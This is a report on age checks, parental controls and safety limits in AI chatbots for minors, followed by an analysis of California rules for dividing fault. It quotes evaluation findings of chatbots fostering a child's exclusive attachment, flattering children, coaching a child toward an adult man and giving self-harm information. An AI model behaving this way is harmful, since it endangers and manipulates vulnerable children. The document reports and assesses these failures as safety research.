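A signal from the device or app store avoids some of these problems. With ITIF's proposed child flag, for example, chatbots would not need to collect an ID. California's Adam's Law will rely mainly on such signals. There seem to be no reliable figures yet on how often they are wrong. Much will also depend on families, because an optional flag does nothing on a shared tablet that nobody has set up.

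School accounts should be the most accurate about a user's age, because a school already has each pupil's birth date. But Common Sense Media found that the school version of Gemini used very little of that information. Administrators could mark a group of pupils as under 18, but a kindergartner and a 17-year-old in that group would get the same replies to the same questions.

For a general chatbot, the least intrusive workable approach is probably to use a device signal where a parent has set one and to estimate age from behavior everywhere else. The company would then need documents or selfies only from people who dispute the result.

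### Who controls each limit

The table gives one example of each common limit. It assumes that the provider has correctly identified the user as a minor.

| Limit | Example | Who sets it | On by default? | Can the child undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No access | Open-ended chat on Character.AI | The provider | Yes | No |
| Time limits | Quiet hours in ChatGPT | A linked parent | No | Yes, by unlinking, but the parent is told |
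| Memory off | Saved memories in ChatGPT | A linked parent | No, except in some regions | Yes, by unlinking |
| No romantic or sexual role-play | ChatGPT for Teens | The provider | Yes | No |
| Restricted topics | Content filters in Gemini for schools | The provider, for pupils the school marks as under 18 | Yes, for those pupils | No |
| Ending a conversation | Unsafe chats in Gemini for schools | The provider | Yes | Yes, by starting a new chat |
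| Teaching mode | Guided Learning in Gemini for schools | The pupil | No | Yes, at any time |

### Closing a chatbot to minors

Character.AI has adopted the strictest limit of any major companion app. In October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by November 25. Until then, it would limit them to two hours a day and gradually reduce that time, Fortune (2025) reported. The company also promised a new age-assurance system. Child-safety advocates praised the decision, while others questioned how the age checks would work, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025).

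The company began closing the chats on November 24, starting in the United States. TechRadar's *Character.ai launches Stories to keep teens engaged* describes one replacement, illustrated stories in which teenagers choose how the characters and plot develop. Teenagers can also make videos and streams with the characters, according to a guide from eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. A story with a limited set of choices gives a child far less opportunity to confide in a character.

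If the age check works, this ban leaves no gaps in long conversations because it stops minors from starting them. The evidence on whether the check works is mixed. An undated guide from Hwb, the Welsh government's education site, describes no verification beyond a birth date, which users can easily fake. But it describes the ban as unfinished, so the guide may be out of date.

KORA later tested 11 popular apps by having an AI system play a child. In KORA's *We Evaluated the AI Apps Kids Use Most*, Character.AI tells a simulated lonely 10-year-old, "I’d choose you every day. No judging, no leaving, ever." KORA ran the test months after the ban took effect, but it did not set up an app for a child unless the sign-up process required it, so Character.AI may have treated the user as an adult. The reply is better evidence of what a child could encounter after getting past the age check than of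 how often the check fails. Character.AI's bankruptcy also makes the restriction's future uncertain, since a new owner or licensee might change it.

Other companies have different rules. Anthropic bars minors from its chatbot, Claude, and limits its classroom product to teachers, as Jiang notes. Meta lets teenagers use its AI characters only if a parent approves, according to ITIF.

ITIF objects to complete bans because they remove support that is available at any hour, and a lonely teenager may have no good substitute at midnight. That is a reason to keep some service open to teenagers, but it does not justify letting a 10-year-old use a product that encourages exclusive attachment.

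### Time and memory

ChatGPT's quiet hours block access at times a parent chooses. They do not limit total time, so a teenager who cannot use ChatGPT after ten at night could still spend the whole evening on it.

ChatGPT also reminds teenagers to take breaks, whether or not they have a linked parent. The Next Web reported that the reminders now appear more often and emphasize that ChatGPT is an AI and that nobody has to answer it immediately. They may help a teenager who has lost track of time, but they will probably do less for one who keeps talking because nobody else is awake.

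Memory affects how personal a chatbot seems. If ChatGPT can use saved memories, it can bring up last week's quarrel with a friend without the teenager mentioning it again. A parent whose account is linked to the teenager's can turn memory off, but this affects only what ChatGPT carries between conversations. ChatGPT still uses earlier messages within a conversation, so if a teenager returns to the same chat every night, it can still draw on much of what they told it before. OpenAI also warns that some changes apply only to new conversations, so turning memory off may not affect the chat that worried the parent.

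Turning memory off can weaken tutoring and safety in the same ways as New York's ban on using earlier disclosures. A provider could keep information about schoolwork and acute danger without letting the chatbot bring up everything else a child has told it.

### Romantic role-play and emotional attachment

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) sets rules for how ChatGPT treats users under 18. It should not talk to them romantically, lead them to rely on it emotionally or suggest that it can feel anything. Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, says it should not call itself a friend either. The model can break these rules. A parent with a linked account may be able to turn off the filter for sensitive content, but the other protections for teenagers stay on.

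A child can become emotionally attached to a chatbot even if it never flirts. In KORA's test of 32 models, the average score was 27 percent on scenarios about one-sided emotional attachment and 28 percent on scenarios about mental health. Telling the models that the user was a child raised their scores on psychological and emotional safety by 14 points, about half as much as it raised their overall scores. Knowing a user's age therefore seems to help less than average with one of the main dangers of AI companions.

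In KORA, how often a model suggested involving a parent, teacher or other trusted adult statistically accounted for 77 percent of the variation in overall scores between models. Avoiding humanlike behavior accounted for about 1 percent. These results only weakly support the view that rules against humanlike chatbots are a distraction. An AI judge graded the conversations and may have rewarded referrals to adults directly. A humanlike manner might also matter mainly over weeks, which a short simulated conversation cannot show.

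The newest models in that test included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3, but their makers have since released others. Newer models were not always safer. GPT-5.4 scored lower than GPT-5.2, and Gemini 3 models scored lower than Gemini 2.5 Flash. Anthropic's models had the highest median score among the companies Herlin compares, at 75 percent, compared with 55 percent for OpenAI's and 13 percent for Mistral's. However, Anthropic does not let minors use Claude.

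### Restricted topics

Common Sense Media found in January 2026 that school administrators could decide which pupils had access to Gemini, but could not turn off particular topics. A pupil with access could therefore discuss mental health problems such as depression with it at any hour.

Gemini handled conversations about mental health badly when Common Sense Media's reviewers tested it. They covered 13 common topics, including self-harm, eating disorders and psychosis, and gave it an overall rating of "High Risk". Gemini often missed symptoms unless the reviewers described them clearly in a short chat. In one test it correctly raised concern about symptoms of psychosis, then dropped it when the reviewer posing as a pupil denied that anything was wrong. It also described symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder as a "superpower".

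Topic filters can work on one message and fail on the next. In another test on an account marked as under 18, Gemini responded appropriately to a statement about self-harm and then gave dangerous information in its next reply. The reviewers also found that Gemini sometimes refused sexual questions and sometimes answered them in detail.

The assessment mainly reports examples, so it does not show how often pupils would encounter these failures. The Youth AI Safety Institute, the part of Common Sense Media that runs such tests, uses both single questions and longer exchanges. Companies whose products it evaluates provide some of its funding, but the institute says it alone controls the results.

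The assessment rates Gemini as a product, without specifying a model version. The Institute has not withdrawn the rating, and Torney was still relying on it in August 2026. Google has since changed its default settings for school accounts more than once, but those settings determine which pupils can use Gemini, not how it responds.

The versions of Gemini that children use at home did no better. Common Sense Media's *Google’s Gemini Platforms for Kids and Teens Pose Risks Despite Added Filters* (2025) rated both the under-13 and teen versions "High Risk". It described them as adult products with some safety features added.

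Google's AI Search, which includes the AI Mode that Emma used, received the Institute's worst rating. Common Sense Media's *Google's AI Search Poses Unacceptable Risk to Kids* (2026) reports that AI Search repeatedly missed signs of children in crisis. According to Torney, it failed in all five categories of severe harm the Institute tested. The Institute published these results in July 2026, four months after Emma's crisis. They make her parents' account more plausible, but they do not show what Google's system wrote to her.

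### Ending a conversation in a crisis

The school version of Gemini ends conversations that it classifies as unsafe, and the pupil must start a new chat to continue. Common Sense Media counts this as a strength, because Gemini's safeguards weaken as a conversation gets longer.

Ending a conversation with a suicidal pupil may take away their only outlet without bringing in a person to help. If the pupil starts a new chat, the AI may not have the messages that revealed the danger. A better design would keep the crisis information on the screen, carry the warning into the next chat and alert an adult. OpenAI does not list ending a conversation among its protections for teenagers. It relies instead on safer replies and, for linked accounts, alerts.

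A referral is useful only if it reaches someone who can help. KORA found that Meta AI gave a simulated teenager with anorexia a helpline number that had been disconnected since 2023. Eight of the 11 apps had no real way for a child to report abuse to an authority that could act. A company can find faults like these with a simple check and fix them without a better model.

### Teaching modes that do not lock

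Gemini's Guided Learning mode responds to a pupil with questions instead of simply giving answers. Common Sense Media found that this could help pupils who wanted to learn, but pupils could return to the ordinary chatbot at any time. Guided Learning also wrote whole essays and completed worksheets when the reviewers asked. Teachers could create a custom version of Gemini for an assignment, called a Gem, but could not require pupils to use it.

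ChatGPT's study mode has a similar weakness. A linked parent can make new conversations start in study mode, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Teens* adds that either the teenager or the parent can schedule study hours for the same purpose. But study hours do not block access to ChatGPT, and neither setting applies to all of its features. OpenAI describes study mode only as a control over how a conversation starts.

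Since August 2026, ChatGPT has also tried to detect when a teenager is using it to avoid doing an assignment, so that it can suggest study mode. This reminder is part of the default teenage version, so it can reach families who have never opened the settings. Jonas said randomized trials of study mode showed gains in performance, but declined to give figures.

Even with a true lock on one tutor, a pupil would still be able to get answers from a search page without facing the tutor's questions. Torney reports that Google's AI Search completed all 180 homework assignments in the Institute's tests. A locked mode is therefore most useful during a supervised lesson or on a device where the school also controls the other tools. At home, it mainly helps a pupil who has decided to study and wants to avoid temptation.

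### Why a tutor is easier to limit

A tutor has a bounded task, so a teacher or auditor can check whether it did that task properly, such as whether it explained an equation or just gave the answer. The 180 homework assignments are a good example of such a check because the outcome of each is fairly clear. A tutor can also refer a pupil to an adult without becoming less useful. If a girl tells a math tutor that she feels hopeless, it can stop the lesson and help her reach someone, and she can return to the math another day.

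An AI companion's product is open-ended conversation. No lesson plan shows when the conversation has gone on too long or moved away from its purpose. A companion that regularly sends a lonely boy to his parents or friends is safer for him, but it gives him fewer reasons to come back. Character.AI could not remove open-ended chat for teenagers and still offer them its main service, so it offered them a different product.

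KORA's app test gives some support to this distinction. The school apps handled conversations more safely than the companions and general assistants. KORA held 104 conversations with each of 11 apps, four for each of 26 risks. An AI system played a child aged 10 to 12 or 13 to 17, and another graded the replies. Of the 1,144 conversations, 47 percent failed. KORA combined those grades with 22 checks of features such as sign-up and account settings, and gave no app an A.

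The failures mostly involved ordinary conversations. Ten apps accepted a child's full name, home address and school routine without cautioning the child, and seven coached a child on getting closer to a man in his twenties. One went along with a teenager skipping sports practice to keep talking to it. Most apps did better with explicit subjects such as sexual abuse and hate speech. The best predictor of safe behavior was whether an app avoided flattering the child. KORA's earlier test of models did not examine flattery, so this result need not conflict with KORA's finding about referrals to adults.

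The test has important limits, most of which KORA acknowledges. Real children may write differently from an AI system playing a child, and the conversations were too short to show an attachment forming. Four conversations per risk are also too few to compare two apps closely on any one risk. The test covered only English-language use in the United States, and each app may have changed since. OpenAI has begun to publish its own tests of how its models treat users under 18, covering subjects such as self-harm and eating disorders, but a company's tests of its own products cannot replace independent ones.

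A product called a tutor does not necessarily have a tutor's limits. In KORA's test of 32 models, the lowest scores included 16 percent on academic dishonesty and 14 percent on the risk that children stop thinking for themselves. School apps may do better because their makers restrict what the underlying model can do. But Gemini for schools had few such restrictions, and Common Sense Media found that it shared the consumer version's safety problems. A school choosing an AI tutor should test whether it stays on the subject except when a pupil is in danger.

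### Which limits need an adult

Limits that a provider builds into every minor's account work without an adult's involvement. In ChatGPT these include a ban on romantic role-play, a filter for sensitive content, break reminders and homework reminders. They can protect a child whose parents have never heard of the service. They also remain if a teenager unlinks their account from a parent's, because they depend on the user's age.

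Quiet hours, memory settings and study mode by default mainly help families who link accounts and configure these features, and there are probably few such families. A school administrator can do more, because their settings apply to every pupil, including those whose parents would never have changed anything. But in Gemini, administrators mostly control whether pupils have access at all.

ChatGPT's automatic limits act mainly on the content of replies, while a parent must turn on the settings that could interrupt months of nightly conversation. The families least likely to configure anything therefore have the least protection against long, dependent use. From July 2027, Adam's Law will require children's accounts in California to start with memory off and time limits on. Younger children will still need an adult nearby, because default settings cannot provide the direct supervision that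 Common Sense Media recommends whenever a child aged 6 to 12 uses AI.

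## Dividing responsibility when more than one party failed

When a provider, a school and a parent have all been careless, a court can hold each responsible for the same injury and assign each a percentage of the fault. In California, providers have a financial reason to blame families, because any percentage assigned to a parent or school reduces what the provider owes for the child's suffering, even if the child cannot collect that share from anyone else.

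### Several causes of one injury

Suppose a company's companion app encourages a girl to hide her despair, a school counselor ignores a warning about her, and her father notices that she has stopped eating but doesn't ask why. If care by any one of these parties would have kept her safe, each party's failure is a cause of her injury under the but-for test.

The but-for test gives the strange result that neither party is responsible when either failure alone would have caused the harm. If two fires merge and burn down a house that each could have destroyed, both fire-setters can say that the house would have burned anyway, but courts hold both liable.

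California juries decide whether a defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm, meaning that it contributed more than trivially. It does not have to be the only factor. But conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it, except when each of two causes was enough to produce the harm on its own. A provider can therefore win by persuading the jury that the child would have come to the same harm without a chatbot.

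A parent's failure to step in does not usually end the provider's responsibility. Under section 452 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a defendant whose carelessness threatens someone ordinarily remains liable even if a third person should have prevented the harm. An exception applies when the whole duty to prevent the harm has passed to the third person. A provider that sent a parent a clear alert might rely on that exception.

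### Joint liability, several liability and a parent's share

Under comparative fault, courts divide or reduce damages according to each party's share of the blame. If one party has no money, who pays its share depends on whether liability is joint or several. Under joint liability, the injured person can collect all the damages owed from any one defendant, who must then try to recover the others' shares. Under several liability, each defendant pays only its own share, so the injured person loses the share of any defendant who cannot pay.

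California uses both rules. According to the California Supreme Court's *Evangelatos v. Superior Court*, voters approved Proposition 51 in June 1986 after complaints that wealthy defendants with little fault were paying for everyone else. Under the measure, liability remains joint for economic loss, which section 1431.2 of the Civil Code defines as "objectively verifiable monetary losses" such as medical expenses and lost earnings. Liability for non-economic loss, such as pain and emotional distress, is several only.

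A parent's fault reduces the parent's own claim but not the child's. If a jury finds a mother 15 percent at fault for her son's death, she loses 15 percent of her own damages. In 1839 a New York court blamed a two-year-old for his parents' carelessness after a sleigh ran him over in the road, but American courts have since abandoned that approach.

Under California's Proposition 51, a provider owes a child only its own share of her non-economic loss, so each percentage point of fault the jury assigns to her father reduces what she can collect from the provider. To recover the rest, she would have to sue her father, which parental immunity would prevent in many other states.

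A provider can also ask the parents to pay part of the damages. In *American Motorcycle Association v. Superior Court* (1978), a teenager was severely injured in a motorcycle race for novices and sued the association that organized it. The association alleged that his parents had failed to supervise him, and the California Supreme Court let it claim a share of the damages from them.

When a defendant blames the parents, they have a conflict of interest, because they usually run the child's lawsuit. In the California Supreme Court's *Leung v. Verdugo Hills Hospital* (2012), a boy who suffered brain damage as a newborn sued his pediatrician and the hospital through his mother. The jury assigned 5 percent of the fault to his parents. A parent who might have to pay part of the damages has a reason to settle early, so the child may need an independent guardian or lawyer.

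### When the school is immune

A California jury can assign fault to a party that will never pay. The California Supreme Court established this in *DaFonte v. Up-Right* (1992), in which a 15-year-old was injured at work. Workers' compensation barred him from suing his employer for damages, but the employer's fault still reduced what the machine's manufacturer owed him for non-economic loss. In *Taylor v. John Crane, Inc.* (2003), the jury assigned 16 percent of the fault to the US Navy and 31 percent to the defendant, and the California Court of Appeal let the Navy's share stand despite its immunity.

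However, a jury can assign fault only to someone who committed a legal wrong, even if that person is immune from paying for it. In *Richards v. Owens-Illinois, Inc.* (1997), the California Supreme Court considered a statute that said tobacco companies were "not liable" for certain injuries. The court read the statute to mean that the companies had committed no wrong, so an asbestos company could not reduce the damages it owed by blaming them.

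A school's share of fault therefore depends on why the school does not have to pay. In *LeRoy v. Yarboi*, the court described section 44808 of California's Education Code as an immunity that applies even to a district that has breached a duty. On that reading, a jury could assign the district a percentage of fault. If a court instead held that the school owed the pupil no duty in the evening, there would be no fault to assign to the school.

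Defense lawyers use this rule widely. Hawkins Parnell & Young's *Who Goes on the Verdict Form*, written about asbestos cases, advises them to be ready to blame employers, bankrupt companies and entities that are immune from suit.

### A worked case in California

Suppose a 14-year-old girl survives a crisis that followed months of conversation with an AI companion. She has $400,000 of economic loss and $600,000 of non-economic loss. The jury finds her not at fault and assigns 60 percent of the fault to the provider, 25 percent to her school and 15 percent to her father.

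1. *Economic loss.* Liability is joint, so she can collect the $400,000 from any of the three, but only once.
2. *Non-economic loss.* Liability is several. The provider owes 60 percent of $600,000, which is $360,000. The school owes $150,000 and her father $90,000.
3. *The most the provider can owe her.* This is $400,000 + $360,000 = $760,000.
4. *Settling up afterward.* If the provider paid all the economic loss, it could seek $100,000 from the school and $60,000 from her father. The provider would then have paid $600,000 in total, or 60 percent of the whole.

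If the girl does not sue her father, she can collect $910,000. The table compares this case with one in which the school is immune and one in which it owed no duty. In the last column, the jury divides the school's 25 percent between the provider and the father in proportion to their own shares, so the provider has 80 percent of the fault and the father 20 percent.

| | School can be sued | School is immune | School owed no duty |
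|---|---|---|---|
| Economic loss she can collect | $400,000 | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Provider's non-economic share | $360,000 | $360,000 | $480,000 |
| School's non-economic share | $150,000 | $150,000, which nobody pays | None |
| Father's non-economic share | $90,000 | $90,000 | $120,000 |
| Most she can collect from the provider | $760,000 | $760,000 | $880,000 |
| Most she can collect in total | $1,000,000 | $850,000 | $1,000,000 |

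If the school is immune, the girl recovers $150,000 less. The school's $100,000 share of the economic loss would fall on the provider, and probably also on her father, because a defendant generally cannot demand a contribution from someone who is immune to the original claim. She would recover more if the school had owed her no duty than if it was careless but immune.

The provider's maximum could be $60,000 lower if a court followed the trial judgment in *Leung*, which made the hospital jointly liable for only 95 percent of the economic loss, leaving out the parents' 5 percent. The Supreme Court did not decide whether that deduction was right, because its ruling was about the effect of the pediatrician's settlement.

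How much a provider owes also depends on the type of claim. A California Supreme Court ruling summarized by LexBlog applies Proposition 51's limit to negligence and strict product liability but not to intentional wrongs. Emma's parents accuse Google of negligence and of fraudulent concealment, which is an intentional wrong. A provider found liable for such a wrong could owe a child the full $1,000,000, whatever the school or parents had done.

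Other states divide the same loss differently. In Arizona, liability for nearly all damages is several, meaning each defendant owes only its own share, so the provider in this example would owe at most $600,000. In North Carolina, where Emma lives, a claimant's own carelessness generally defeats a negligence claim completely. Courts there presume that a 13-year-old was not careless unless the defendant proves otherwise, but that presumption would not protect her parents if they brought their own claim.

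### The K.G.M. verdict

The closest jury test of these arguments is a social media case. K.G.M., a 20-year-old Californian, began using YouTube at six and Instagram a few years later. She blamed their design for her anxiety, depression and distorted view of her body. Two other defendants, TikTok and Snap, settled before the trial, leaving Instagram's owner, Meta, and YouTube's owner, Google.

Meta's defense focused mainly on the plaintiff's family life. Its lawyers pointed to medical records of emotional and physical abuse at home and stressed that her therapist had never recorded social media as a factor, according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). YouTube relied more on viewing data that put her use of its short videos at about a minute a day. *Meta and YouTube found liable in landmark child social media harm case* (Huamani and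 Ortutay, 2026) reports that both companies also told jurors about the tools they offer for monitoring and customizing use.

K.G.M.'s side had evidence in her mother's defense. Before the trial, Judge Carolyn Kuhl recorded in the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Minute Order* (2025) that neither mother nor daughter had seen any warning about Instagram's safety. The mother learned of the dangers from *60 Minutes*, long after her daughter had started using the apps, and testified that she would never have given her daughter a phone had she known earlier. Chakraborty adds in *Jury Verdict* that the mother had tried security software, but her daughter was able to bypass it.

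The jury answered seven questions about each company. The questions in the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026) cover whether Meta was negligent in "the design or operation of Instagram", whether it should have known of a danger to minors that users would not realize, and whether it failed to warn them adequately. Jurors also decided whether the negligence and the failure to warn were each a substantial factor in the plaintiff's harm. They answered yes to every question for both companies. Daily Journal's *Landmark verdict targets social media design, awards $6 million* reports a ten-to-two vote on negligence.

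On March 25, 2026, jurors awarded K.G.M. $3 million in compensation, assigning 70 percent of the responsibility to Meta ($2.1 million) and 30 percent to YouTube ($900,000). They added $3 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant for especially bad conduct, by separately setting amounts of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against Google.

The verdict settles less about parental fault than the trial evidence might suggest. The *Verdict Form — Compensatory Damages and Claim of Punitive Conduct* gave jurors 100 percent of the responsibility to divide between Meta and YouTube, with no line for K.G.M.'s mother or school, or for TikTok or Snap. Jurors could have accepted that K.G.M.'s home life contributed to her illness and still answered every question as they did.

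Kuhl refused to order a new trial on June 9 (Insurance Journal, 2026). She found substantial evidence that Instagram's features had harmed K.G.M. "regardless of the content that was ultimately viewed or shared" (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*). Both companies appealed in July (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026).

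The next case should have tested parental fault more directly, because R.K.C., a 17-year-old from Florida, still lived under his father's supervision. R.K.C.'s lawyer told Luciano-Adams (2026, *After Landmark Verdict, Next Trial Over Social Media Harms Focuses on Teen*) that he wanted a verdict where "the parents are going to be faulted" for not taking the phone away. But days before jury selection, R.K.C. settled with three companies and dropped his claims against Meta without payment. A replacement trial also ended in settlements on November 2, according to Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*.

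### Why the verdict is only partial guidance for AI

Jurors in K.G.M.'s case could hold either company liable for features such as endless scrolling and automatic playback, but not for showing or recommending other people's posts, according to the instructions quoted in *Why the Feel-Good K.G.M. Social Media Verdict is Troubling* (Calvert, 2026). A chatbot's replies are the provider's own output, and families often complain about the replies themselves. A jury in an AI case may therefore hear much more about particular conversations. That could help the family, but the provider could raise a free-speech defense to claims about what the chatbot said.

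R Street Institute's *What K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms Means for Liability and Free Speech* raises the problem, which also arose in *Garcia*, of separating an AI system's design from its words. But the institute accepts that a company selling a chatbot as a companion will find it harder to deny that it expected people to rely on the chatbot.

A case against an AI provider could be stronger than K.G.M.'s if the provider had notice that a particular child was at risk. Her claim was about features that affected young users in general, while a chatbot provider may have flagged the child who was later harmed. But her jury did not have to decide whether anyone at Meta should have stepped in to help her, so the verdict gives little support to a duty of supervision. As a trial verdict, it also does not bind other courts.

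### Whether parental controls should reduce the provider's share

Whether the provider took reasonable care and whether the parent did are separate questions, and parental controls are relevant to both. A reliable control that families can easily find is some evidence of the provider's care, even if a particular parent never used it. It should count for much less if the provider knows that few families turn it on, because the provider can then foresee that most children will not have its protection and could have turned it on by default.

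In the worked case, moving ten percentage points of fault from the provider to the father would save the provider $60,000 in non-economic damages and let it seek another $40,000 from him toward the economic loss. A jury should therefore look closely at what the father could have done with the control before assigning him that fault.

Suppose the provider tells a father at seven in the evening that his daughter has written about suicide and named a date, and he reads the message and goes to bed. He should bear a substantial share of the fault for what happens that night, and the provider's share should fall because its warning gave him a real chance to protect her. But he is not responsible for distress that the chatbot had already caused over the previous two months. If the evidence allows, the jury should separate the earlier harm from the later harm before dividing the fault for each. The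 father's share should be smaller if the alert was vague or he never opened it.

A mother who did not know that linked accounts existed should usually bear no responsibility for failing to create one. If the provider let her daughter join without contacting an adult, the provider's design partly caused her ignorance. She might deserve a small share of the responsibility if she had deleted a plain message about the controls, and a larger one if she also knew that her daughter was in distress and using the chatbot every night.

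A father who linked his account to his teenage son's to supervise the son's AI use has done what the provider asked of him. If his son removes the link and the provider does not tell him, the father is not at fault for relying on it. If the provider does tell him, he should ask his son why, and he is at fault if he does not respond within a reasonable time. The provider accepted some of the risk by letting teenagers unlink their accounts.

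The son could also bear some of the responsibility. R Street argues that courts should take account of users who repeatedly and deliberately defeat meaningful safeguards. A court would compare him with a reasonably careful child of the same age, so unlinking an account would count against him less at 13 than at 17, and less still if he was already in crisis. Any percentage of fault the jury assigned him would reduce all his damages, including his medical bills.
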